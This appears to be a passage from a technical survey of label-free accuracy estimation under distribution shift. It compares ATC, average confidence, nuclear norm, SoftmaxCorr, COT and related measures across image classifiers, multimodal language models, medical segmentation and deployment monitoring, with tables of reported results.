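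The best evidence that collapse matters for ranking comes from class transport distance (CTD), a measure that ignores confidence. CTD is the share of predictions that would have to move to another class to make the predicted classes equally common. It is 0 for the spread model and 2/3 for the collapsed one. Deng and colleagues ranked the networks by CTD, lowest first, and got a ρ of 0.959 on noisy CIFAR-10, compared with 0.049 for average confidence. On the slides, CTD gave a ρ of 0.572.

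The 2024 study measured the true performance of models on the slides and DomainNet by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, and the 2025 study seems to have done the same. A classifier that calls every patch a tumour has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of 0.33. Because macro-F1 penalises such collapse more heavily than accuracy does, the comparison on the slides may favour measures that detect it.

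### Measures that add dispersity

Other measures combine dispersity with confidence. They all start from the prediction matrix P, which has one row of softmax probabilities for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the K classes.

**Prediction-class entropy** relies almost entirely on dispersity. It averages each column to get the mean probability p̄ⱼ of each class, then takes the entropy of those means.

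Class entropy = −Σⱼ p̄ⱼ ln p̄ⱼ

**Mutual information** subtracts the average entropy of the individual rows from the class entropy, so a model scores high only if its individual predictions are confident and together spread across the classes.

**The nuclear norm** is the sum of the singular values of P, which measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction. If all rows are the same, P extends in only one direction, so only one singular value is above zero. Deng and colleagues divide the sum by its largest possible value.

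Nuclear norm = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √(min(n, K) · n)

The spread model's singular values are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 2.4, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.80. The collapsed model has a single singular value of 1.41, which gives 0.47 after the same division. The score still depends on confidence, so the collapsed model's score would rise to 0.58 if it gave class 1 a probability of 1 every time.

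Tu and colleagues' **SoftmaxCorr** score is the cosine similarity between the matrix C = PᵀP/n and a reference matrix R. The diagonal of C is large when predictions are certain, and its off-diagonal entries show which classes the model confuses. R has the expected share of each class on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

SoftmaxCorr = Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼRᵢⱼ / (‖C‖ ‖R‖)

**COT** also belongs here because it assigns labels in fixed class proportions. For the collapsed model, it assigns class 1 to one input, with an error of 0.2 (one minus the probability of that class). It must assign classes 2 and 3 to the other two inputs, with an error of 0.9 each, so the estimated error is the average, 67%.

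| Score | Spread model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | .80 | .80 |
| Class entropy | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| Mutual information | 0.46 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm | .80 | .47 |
| SoftmaxCorr | .94 | .58 |
| Accuracy estimated by COT | 80% | 33% |

Lu and colleagues proved that COT never estimates a lower error than average confidence does. If the class mix has not changed, COT's estimate also has a lower bound that average confidence lacks. However badly calibrated the model is, the estimate is at least half the share of predictions that would have to change class to match that mix.

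The measures that combine both properties ranked models far better on the datasets where ATC failed. The table gives ρ from the 2025 study, with the sign of COT reversed so that higher is better for every measure.

| Target data | ATC | Nuclear norm | SoftmaxCorr | COT | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | .220 | .939 | .931 | .955 | .810 |
| Hospital slides | .111 | .772 | .630 | .682 | .581 |
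| DomainNet | .706 | .919 | .855 | .896 | .632 |
| ImageNet-A | .828 | .839 | .964 | .757 | −.554 |
| ImageNet-V2 | .994 | .939 | .921 | .828 | .483 |
| CINIC (CIFAR-10 plus similar ImageNet pictures) | .949 | .727 | .821 | .705 | .851 |

In the last two rows, where the shift is mild, ATC was clearly better. The other four measures don't use source accuracy in this study. Much of the evidence for the nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr comes from the group that first applied them to this problem. In the larger ODP-Bench comparison, ATC ranked models better on average than the nuclear norm.

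Tu and colleagues split SoftmaxCorr into a certainty score and a diversity score to test whether it needs both. On DomainNet, ρ was 0.412 for certainty alone, 0.139 for diversity alone and 0.740 for SoftmaxCorr. On ImageNet-V2, the values were 0.619, 0.551 and 0.921.

However, SoftmaxCorr needs the expected class shares. Tu and colleagues get these by running a large vision-language model on the target images and averaging its probabilities. This is easy for photographs of everyday objects, but may not be for tissue samples. The vision-language model's errors do not seem to matter much. On ObjectNet, a less accurate one gave nearly as good a ranking, and using the true class shares improved the ranking only a little.

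Measuring dispersity also requires enough images to represent the classes. With only 1% of CINIC, SoftmaxCorr's ρ fell from 0.821 to 0.596, but 5% was enough to restore it. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues kept between 20% and 90% of each ImageNet-C set, and the R² between the nuclear norm and each network's accuracy stayed above 0.96.

### When the classes really are unbalanced

All these measures depend on an assumption about the true class mix, usually that the classes are about equally common. If the three inputs in the example all belonged to class 1, the collapsed model would be right on all three and the spread model on only one. The prediction matrices would not change, so the nuclear norm, class entropy and COT with equal class shares would still rank the spread model first.

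iWildCam, the collection of camera-trap photographs, is a real case, because some animal species appear far more often than others. The 2025 study again scored true performance by macro-F1.

| Measure | ρ on iWildCam |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | .912 |
| DoC | .911 |
| Nuclear norm | .876 |
| COT | .864 |
| ATC | .835 |
| CTD | .827 |
| SoftmaxCorr | .619 |
| Mutual information | −.190 |
| Class entropy | −.415 |

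Average confidence, which was useless on noisy CIFAR-10, did better here than every measure that includes dispersity. Class entropy ranked the models partly in reverse, because it gives a low score to a good model that correctly predicts the common species often and a high score to a poor model that scatters its predictions. Class entropy also correlated negatively with accuracy on ImageNet-A, which Deng and colleagues also describe as unbalanced.

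The nuclear norm ranked models almost as well under class imbalance. Deng and colleagues attribute this to its lack of an explicit assumption about class shares, which is plausible, though they didn't isolate the cause. They also count SoftmaxCorr among the measures that stayed strong under imbalance, which fits its 0.964 on ImageNet-A but not its 0.619 on iWildCam. The iWildCam result may be lower because the vision-language model misjudged how common each species was.

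In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues had already run their test, with ATC included, on unbalanced versions of ImageNet-C, using all 19 corruption types at the second of five strengths. When the rarest class had at most a fifth as many images as the most common, the nuclear norm and mutual information drifted away from the lines fitted to balanced data, while ATC was steadier. When the rarest class had a tenth as many, the nuclear norm's estimates were inaccurate.

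The 2025 version of the experiment added CTD and class entropy, and both did poorly at every level of imbalance. The experiment tests one network across datasets, so it doesn't directly show how imbalance would affect a ranking of many models. The ranking would stay the same if imbalance shifted every model's score by the same amount.

If the class mix is known, comparing predictions with that mix instead of an even one corrects the problem. COT can do this directly, because the user chooses the proportions in which it assigns labels. Deng and colleagues tried a smaller correction to the nuclear norm, estimating the class mix from the model's predictions and reducing the number of classes K in the divisor accordingly. With 1,000 classes, where the rarest are a tenth as common as the most common, K falls to 928 and the score rises by about 4%. This improved the estimates on unbalanced data,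 but they chose the size of the reduction by experiment on ImageNet and present it only as a starting point.

The class mix at a new site is often unknown. If a classifier labels 80% of a hospital's patches as tumour, it may have collapsed towards predicting that class, or most of the patches may really be tumour. The dispersity measures suit the test slides because those have equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches, but a hospital's own images may not be balanced.

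### Confident mistakes spread over many classes

Dispersity doesn't help if a model's mistakes are spread evenly across classes. A third model could assign the three inputs in the example to classes 2, 3 and 1, each with probability .8. Its prediction matrix would have the same rows as the spread model's in a different order, so every score in this section would be the same for both, even though the spread model's accuracy is 100% and the third model's is 0%.

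The unusual photographs in ObjectNet seem to cause a mild form of this. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues noticed that networks often misclassified these photographs with high confidence, which gave a high nuclear norm. They believe this is why ObjectNet always lay off the line fitted to corrupted images. The nuclear norm still ranked different models well on ObjectNet (ρ = 0.952), presumably because the photographs misled most of them in similar ways.

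A few labels can expose such mistakes. *Predicting is not Understanding* set aside 1% of the patches from the new hospital, fewer than 1,000, and measured each model's accuracy on them. The correlation with accuracy on the remaining patches was 0.9987. On the same slides, the best label-free score in the 2025 study had a ρ of 0.772. Several hundred labelled patches would still leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each model, so they might not separate two models with similar accuracy.

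## Evidence from multimodal models, medical imaging and monitoring

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers with fixed classes. ATC needs one set of probabilities per input and labelled data for the same task, which these classifiers have. Models that write their answers in words usually have neither the probabilities nor the labelled data.

### Ranking models that write their answers

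A large multimodal model writes text answers to questions about images. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step softmax turns its logits into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2025) ranked such models without labels on nine question-answering benchmarks, four with multiple-choice questions and five with free-form answers. The paper gives the number of models as 47 in the abstract, 45 in the introduction and 32 in the description of the experiments.

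When an answer has several tokens, the way their probabilities are combined affects the ranking. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B, with probability .40, and then writes out the text of option B in three more tokens, each with probability .99. The usual score for a token is its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which is higher for less likely tokens. The average over the four tokens is 0.24, the same as for a model that wrote only the letter, with probability .79. Averaging therefore favours models that write out the whole option. The score of the least likely token, −ln .40 = 0.92, does not change when the model adds tokens with higher probabilities.

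Developers often keep the training data of these models private, so Tu and colleagues had to replace the source data to use ATC. They used an existing benchmark with known answers as the labelled set and the least-likely-token score as the measure of confidence. They then set a threshold for each model and applied it to the target benchmark. Because a low score means high confidence, answers that score below the threshold count as correct.

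For each target, they used each of the other benchmarks in turn as the labelled set and averaged the resulting correlations. They did the same for accuracy-on-the-line (AoL), which ranks models by their accuracy on another benchmark. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| Target benchmark | AoL | ATC | Least likely token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science, with images) | .52 | .73 | .80 | .72 |
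| AI2D (science diagrams) | .73 | .80 | .91 | .88 |
| RealWorldQA | .70 | .51 | .63 | .64 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | .54 | .41 | .49 | .50 |
| GQA (visual scenes) | .53 | .39 | .72 | .67 |
| ChartQA | .69 | .95 | .94 | .92 |
| OCRVQA (reading text in images) | .30 | .28 | .64 | .81 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | .69 | .69 | .83 | .81 |
| DocVQA (documents) | .68 | .89 | .92 | .93 |
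| Average | .60 | .63 | .76 | .76 |

ATC, computed from the least-likely-token score, ranked the models worse than a plain average of that score on eight of the nine benchmarks. With image classifiers, ATC ranked models better than average confidence did. The difference is probably due to the labelled data used to set the threshold. For an ImageNet classifier these data come from the same task as the target, but here they come from a different task, where a model may be unusually good or bad and where, as Tu and colleagues point out, uncertainty may be on a different scale.

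OCRVQA supports this explanation. Models' accuracy on it agreed poorly with their accuracy on the other text-reading benchmarks, so AoL fell to 0.30, and ATC also fell, to 0.28. The token scores, which need no second benchmark, still reached 0.64 and 0.81. Tu and colleagues suggested temperature scaling to put the scores of different benchmarks on one scale, but did not test it.

The correlations reported for the token scores are absolute values. Some adjustment for sign is needed because a high negative log-likelihood should go with low accuracy, but taking absolute values would also hide a correlation opposite to the expected direction.

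When a provider does not release token probabilities, one can ask the model the same question several times and measure how similar the answers are. With five repeats, the best version of this method had an average ρ of 0.73. Entropy over the vocabulary did worse than the probability of the chosen token, possibly because vocabularies range from 32,000 to 257,000 tokens.

Similar models are harder to rank. Among 15 variants of LLaVA, the least-likely-token score had a ρ of 0.97 and ATC had 0.85 on TextVQA, where the variants' accuracies spanned more than 20 points. On AI2D, where accuracies spanned only 4 points, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance with 15 models.

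Ranking models by their accuracy on 50 labelled questions worked about as well as ranking them by the best label-free score, the least-likely-token score. The labelled questions gave a ρ of 0.89 on AI2D, 0.35 on MMMU, 0.92 on TextVQA and 0.98 on ChartQA, compared with 0.92, 0.56, 0.82 and 0.93 for the least-likely-token score. Labels are also harder to game, and Tu and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to rank high on confidence while performing poorly.

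### Probabilities and logits in language models

Ranking depends on averages over a dataset, but ATC also depends on whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured this for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, each with two wordings of the instructions. For each answer, they recorded the probability and raw logit of the token for the chosen letter. They then computed the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

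| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

The maximum probability did better than the maximum logit for 10 of the 12 models that allowed a comparison, averaging 64.2% against 62.0%. A likely reason is that softmax removes the common level of the logits. The gap is small, though, and the maximum logit was clearly better for SOLAR.

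Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not better calibrated (r = −0.21). However, the maximum probability separated right from wrong answers better in the more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. Average confidence would therefore have overestimated the accuracy of most of these models. ATC can still work when a model is overconfident, and its scores should become more informative as models improve. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and they answered without writing out any reasoning.

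*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares several ways of getting a confidence score from newer models, using eleven open-weight models and five text-classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Many labels have several tokens, so the first token may not identify the label. For example, if a model gives "very" a probability of 0.6, then "positive" 0.9 and "negative" 0.1, the first token can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", but multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.54 and 0.06. Scores built from token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one appears, gave 0.57 to 0.66.

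However, confidence that the models stated on a five-step verbal scale was the best calibrated. Average confidence needs calibrated scores and ATC needs well-ordered ones, so the two estimators may work best with different scores from the same model. With only five score values, ATC also couldn't set a threshold that separates, say, 83% of answers from the rest.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested ATC on language models, using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step of an answer. ATC needs a single score per answer, so these entropies have to be reduced to one number. With the largest entropy as the score, ATC's average error was between 8 and 9 percentage points. With perplexity, a common measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, it was between 15 and 22 points. The choice of score matters far more for generated answers than for classifiers of short texts, where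 the six scores that Maaz and colleagues compared usually differed by a few tenths of a point.

Small models trained to predict correctness from several features of the trace could match or beat ATC, but the more flexible ones were sensitive to the choice of training data and prone to overfitting when the domain changed. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in estimators trained on the questions, which learn what kinds of question are easy. The plain average of token log-probabilities did at least as well on familiar questions and much better when the questions changed. The paper attributes this to the average measuring how the model generates its answer, which it says does not depend on the distribution of questions. That claim of independence is too strong, since a change in the questions can alter how often answers with a given confidence are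 right.

### A threshold for each class in medical imaging

Medical classifiers usually come with labelled source data, but their classes are often very unequal in size. Confidence then tends to be too high for common classes and too low for rare ones, so Li and colleagues fit a threshold for each predicted class.

| Predicted class | Predictions | Correct | Above a single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
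| Benign | 80 | 60 (75%) | 74 |
| Malignant | 20 | 18 (90%) | 4 |

The threshold gives the right overall accuracy, because 78 predictions exceed it and 78 are correct. If half the predictions at another clinic are malignant, and each kind of prediction is as reliable as before, the true accuracy is 82.5%. But the single threshold counts 92.5% of the benign predictions and 20% of the malignant ones as correct, so ATC estimates 56%. With a separate threshold for each class, ATC would count 75% of the benign predictions and 90% of the malignant ones as correct, and its estimate would be exact.

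A separate temperature can be fitted for each class in the same way. A higher temperature lowers the average confidence of the benign predictions to 75%, and a lower one raises that of the malignant predictions to 90%.

The example assumes that 75% of benign predictions are still correct at the second clinic. If malignant lesions are actually more common there, more of the benign predictions are probably wrong, and the separate thresholds help only to the extent that the classifier's confidence in those predictions also falls.

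Li and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks trained on unbalanced classes, with 95 corrupted test sets each, and on a skin-lesion classifier applied to seven collections from other institutions. They ran ATC with maximum confidence and with energy, here the log-sum-exp of the raw logits. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Target data | Confidence, one threshold | Confidence, per class | Energy, one threshold | Energy, per class |
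|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Skin lesions, seven collections | 8.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Raw logits work well here because ATC sets its threshold on the same scale. Without a threshold, average energy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 differed from the true accuracy by 29, 5 and 42 points on the three tasks. On skin lesions, energy with one threshold beat confidence by more than 3 points, and separate thresholds gave no further improvement. Seven collections are too few to justify recommending energy for medical images in general, particularly as it did worse on CIFAR-10.

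The overall gain that Li and colleagues report for class-specific ATC is weak evidence about medicine, since 190 of the 197 test sets are corrupted photographs of everyday objects. Using a separate temperature for each class barely changed the accuracy estimates. On skin lesions, average confidence had an error of 11.0 points with one temperature and 11.1 with one per class.

Both versions failed when the mix of classes changed greatly. When Li and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on only its two rarest classes, class-specific calibration reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimates to be useful.

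The gains were larger for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scan. Background pixels far outnumber the others, so one threshold fitted to all pixels mostly reflects the background. A network that found no lesion could still be right on nearly every pixel. Researchers therefore score segmentation by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. The errors below are in Dice points, on real scans from machines or sites absent from the training data.

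| Task | Confidence, one threshold | Confidence, per class | Energy, one threshold | Energy, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, 4 other sites | 7.8 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 5.5 |
| Prostate, 5 other datasets | 5.2 | 2.7 | 21.1 | 2.7 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | 40.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 | 28.7 |

No version was usable for brain lesions. Per-class ATC was off by 29 points on scans from new scanners, but by only 2.3 points when software altered scans from the original scanner in 83 ways. Validating it only on these artificial changes would have missed the larger error.

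Li and colleagues also average the calibrated probabilities of three methods, which reduced the skin-lesion error to 3.9 points and the brain-lesion error to 25.5. They picked a different combination for each task and metric. If they used the test results to choose, these errors would be too optimistic.

They recommend about 60 labelled examples per class for fitting. Their method is meant for changes of scanner or imaging protocol, and is not suited to changes in the patient population or in how experts assign labels. If confidence, entropy and energy give very different estimates, they take this as a sign of a more severe shift and advise labelling a small sample.

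A hospital choosing among published segmentation models may have no source data. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (Talks, Marchesini and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by how little their output changes when noise is added to the image or parts of the network are switched off. If a model marks 100 pixels as tumour before the change and 90 after it, with 80 in common, the two regions together cover 110 pixels and the score is 80/110, or 0.73. The method needs only the predictions. It reproduced the average ranking of the entries in a dental-scan competition without using the labels. Scores borrowed from classification, including the nuclear norm, did not rank biomedical models reliably. But a model can be consistently wrong, as Kalita and Singh found with retinal scans.

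### Average confidence on small batches

Most of this research uses test sets with thousands of inputs, but someone monitoring a deployed model may see a few hundred predictions a day and want to know whether accuracy has dropped. Kivimäki and colleagues studied this case with synthetic data, which let them control the shift exactly. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML, whose monitoring software estimates accuracy from average confidence.

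In their first experiment, they drew confidences from a mixture of distributions and marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, so the predictions were calibrated by construction. The shift made low-confidence predictions more common and lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence tracked this drop, but ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy.

Their recipe gives enough detail to calculate the error in ATC's estimate. ATC's threshold comes to about .80. In the shifted data, 80% of the predictions come from a high-confidence group, and nearly all of these are above the threshold, so ATC counts them as correct. Another 15% come from a middling group, of which ATC counts a tenth as correct although half are. The last 5% are almost all wrong, and ATC counts none of them as correct. The estimate is about 80.6%, roughly 3 points below the true accuracy.

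In the second experiment, they trained seven classifiers that are not neural networks, such as logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on data with two features and two classes. The shift raised the share of hard inputs, those near the boundary between the classes, from 20% to 60%, without changing how labels depend on inputs. They calibrated each model with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level, and estimated accuracy on 1,000 random batches of 500 predictions. The table gives the average error in points at the strongest shift for one scenario where the best boundary is a straight line and one where it consists of two circles.

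| Classifier | AC, straight | ATC, straight | AC, circles | ATC, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Random forest | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.6 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.1 | 6.7 | 26.8 | 43.9 |

An error of about 1 point is close to the best possible, because chance alone moves the accuracy of 500 predictions by that much. ATC's error of 6.2 points for XGBoost is worse than the error from assuming that accuracy had not changed, since it had fallen by only 3.1 points, from 91.7% to 88.6%. Averaged over all models and shifts, AC's error was 1.3 points in the first scenario and 4.2 in the second, compared with 4.9 and 12.6 for ATC. DoC's errors were close to AC's, at 1.6 and 4.3 points.

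Some of ATC's error comes from tied confidence scores. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by a vote among the most similar training examples, usually five, so its confidence can only be .6, .8 or 1. No threshold on three values can match an accuracy of 91%, and before calibration ATC's estimate was off by 22 points even without a distribution shift. Isotonic regression also creates ties, which may be why calibration usually made ATC worse in the second scenario.

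AC's error closely followed the calibration error, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across models and shifts. This is expected, because AC's error is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. For ATC with the same calibrated scores, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.61.

Logistic regression shows how AC can fail even when calibration looks perfect on the source data. With circular boundaries, it could not separate the classes, and its accuracy at every stage equals the share of negative examples, which fell from 80.1% to 51.8%. It must have been predicting "negative" for practically every input. Its confidence of about .8 matched its accuracy on the source data, where its calibration error of 0.1% was the lowest of the seven models. As positives became more common, its confidence stayed near .8 and AC was off by 27 points.

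### Why ATC won in 2022 and lost in 2025

Garg and colleagues found ATC far more accurate than AC on most shifted data. The two studies are compatible because the methods have different sources of error. AC's error is the model's overconfidence on the target data, while ATC's is the share of predictions that are wrong but above the confidence threshold, minus the share that are correct but below it.

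Kivimäki and colleagues changed only the proportions of familiar kinds of input, and used flexible, freshly calibrated models. Most of these models stayed only slightly overconfident, which kept the error of average confidence (AC) small, while ATC counted almost all hard inputs as errors. Garg and colleagues tested neural networks on inputs with noise, new styles and new subpopulations. Confidence on such inputs tends to fall more slowly than accuracy, so AC overestimates accuracy.

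ATC's downward bias may then be an advantage. In the first synthetic experiment, average confidence fell by about 6 points under the shift and ATC's estimate by about 9. If a network's confidences changed in the same way but its true accuracy fell to 80% because it was overconfident on the new inputs, AC's estimate would be nearly 4 points too high and ATC's less than 1. Nobody has tested whether this offsetting of overconfidence explains ATC's results on images, but it fits the finding that AC usually overestimates accuracy on images by more than ATC does.

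The size of the test sets matters less. Smaller batches add random error to every estimator, but they don't favour one over another by several points. AC has a practical advantage on small batches because it can also give a range for the batch's accuracy. In 10,000 simulated trials per setting, the 95% ranges contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. These ranges account only for random error, so they can be narrow and wrong when the model is miscalibrated.

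### Monitoring over months and years

Real data can change in ways that synthetic covariate shift leaves out. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tracked one classifier on Telegram data from January to May and another on Reddit data from 2019 to 2023, training each only once, on the first period. It monitored them without labels using one minus average confidence, which is AC's estimate of the error rate.

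| Data | Estimated error, first period | Estimated error, last period | True error, first period | True error, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 21.2% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 34.6% |
| Reddit | 24.1% | 26.8% | 15.3% | 34.5% |

True error rose by about 20 points in both cases, but the estimate rose by only about 3. DoC would have added those 3 points to the first period's error and estimated 16.4% for Telegram in May, less than half the true figure. For Telegram, the estimate fell slightly from March to April while the error rose from 27.5% to 30.9%. The estimate was again useless despite a good rank correlation with error over the five periods, 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit.

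*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes NannyML's version of average confidence as the main open-source method for monitoring without labels in industry, so failures like these matter in practice. Other methods avoid confidence but make their own assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compares two of them on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. It uses two scenarios in which activity appears to fall. In one, users really become less active. In the other, a fault in the data pipeline replaces the activity of a random half of users with zeros.

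Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, on the assumption that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches current records to past ones and keeps the past labels, which assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
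|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did better than assuming no change only when its own assumption held, and neither did better when both changes happened together. Engineers can often tell the two causes apart from pipeline records, such as a log of failed table joins, but not from the model's confidence.

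Some monitors only raise an alarm when performance has probably got worse, which is easier than estimating accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) bases the alarm on disagreement between models and needs no training data after deployment. The method is meant to ignore harmless shifts, and the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, false alarms are rare and harmful shifts reliably trigger the alarm. In the experiments, the share of harmful shifts the method detected varied noticeably from run to run, so it needs careful tuning before use.
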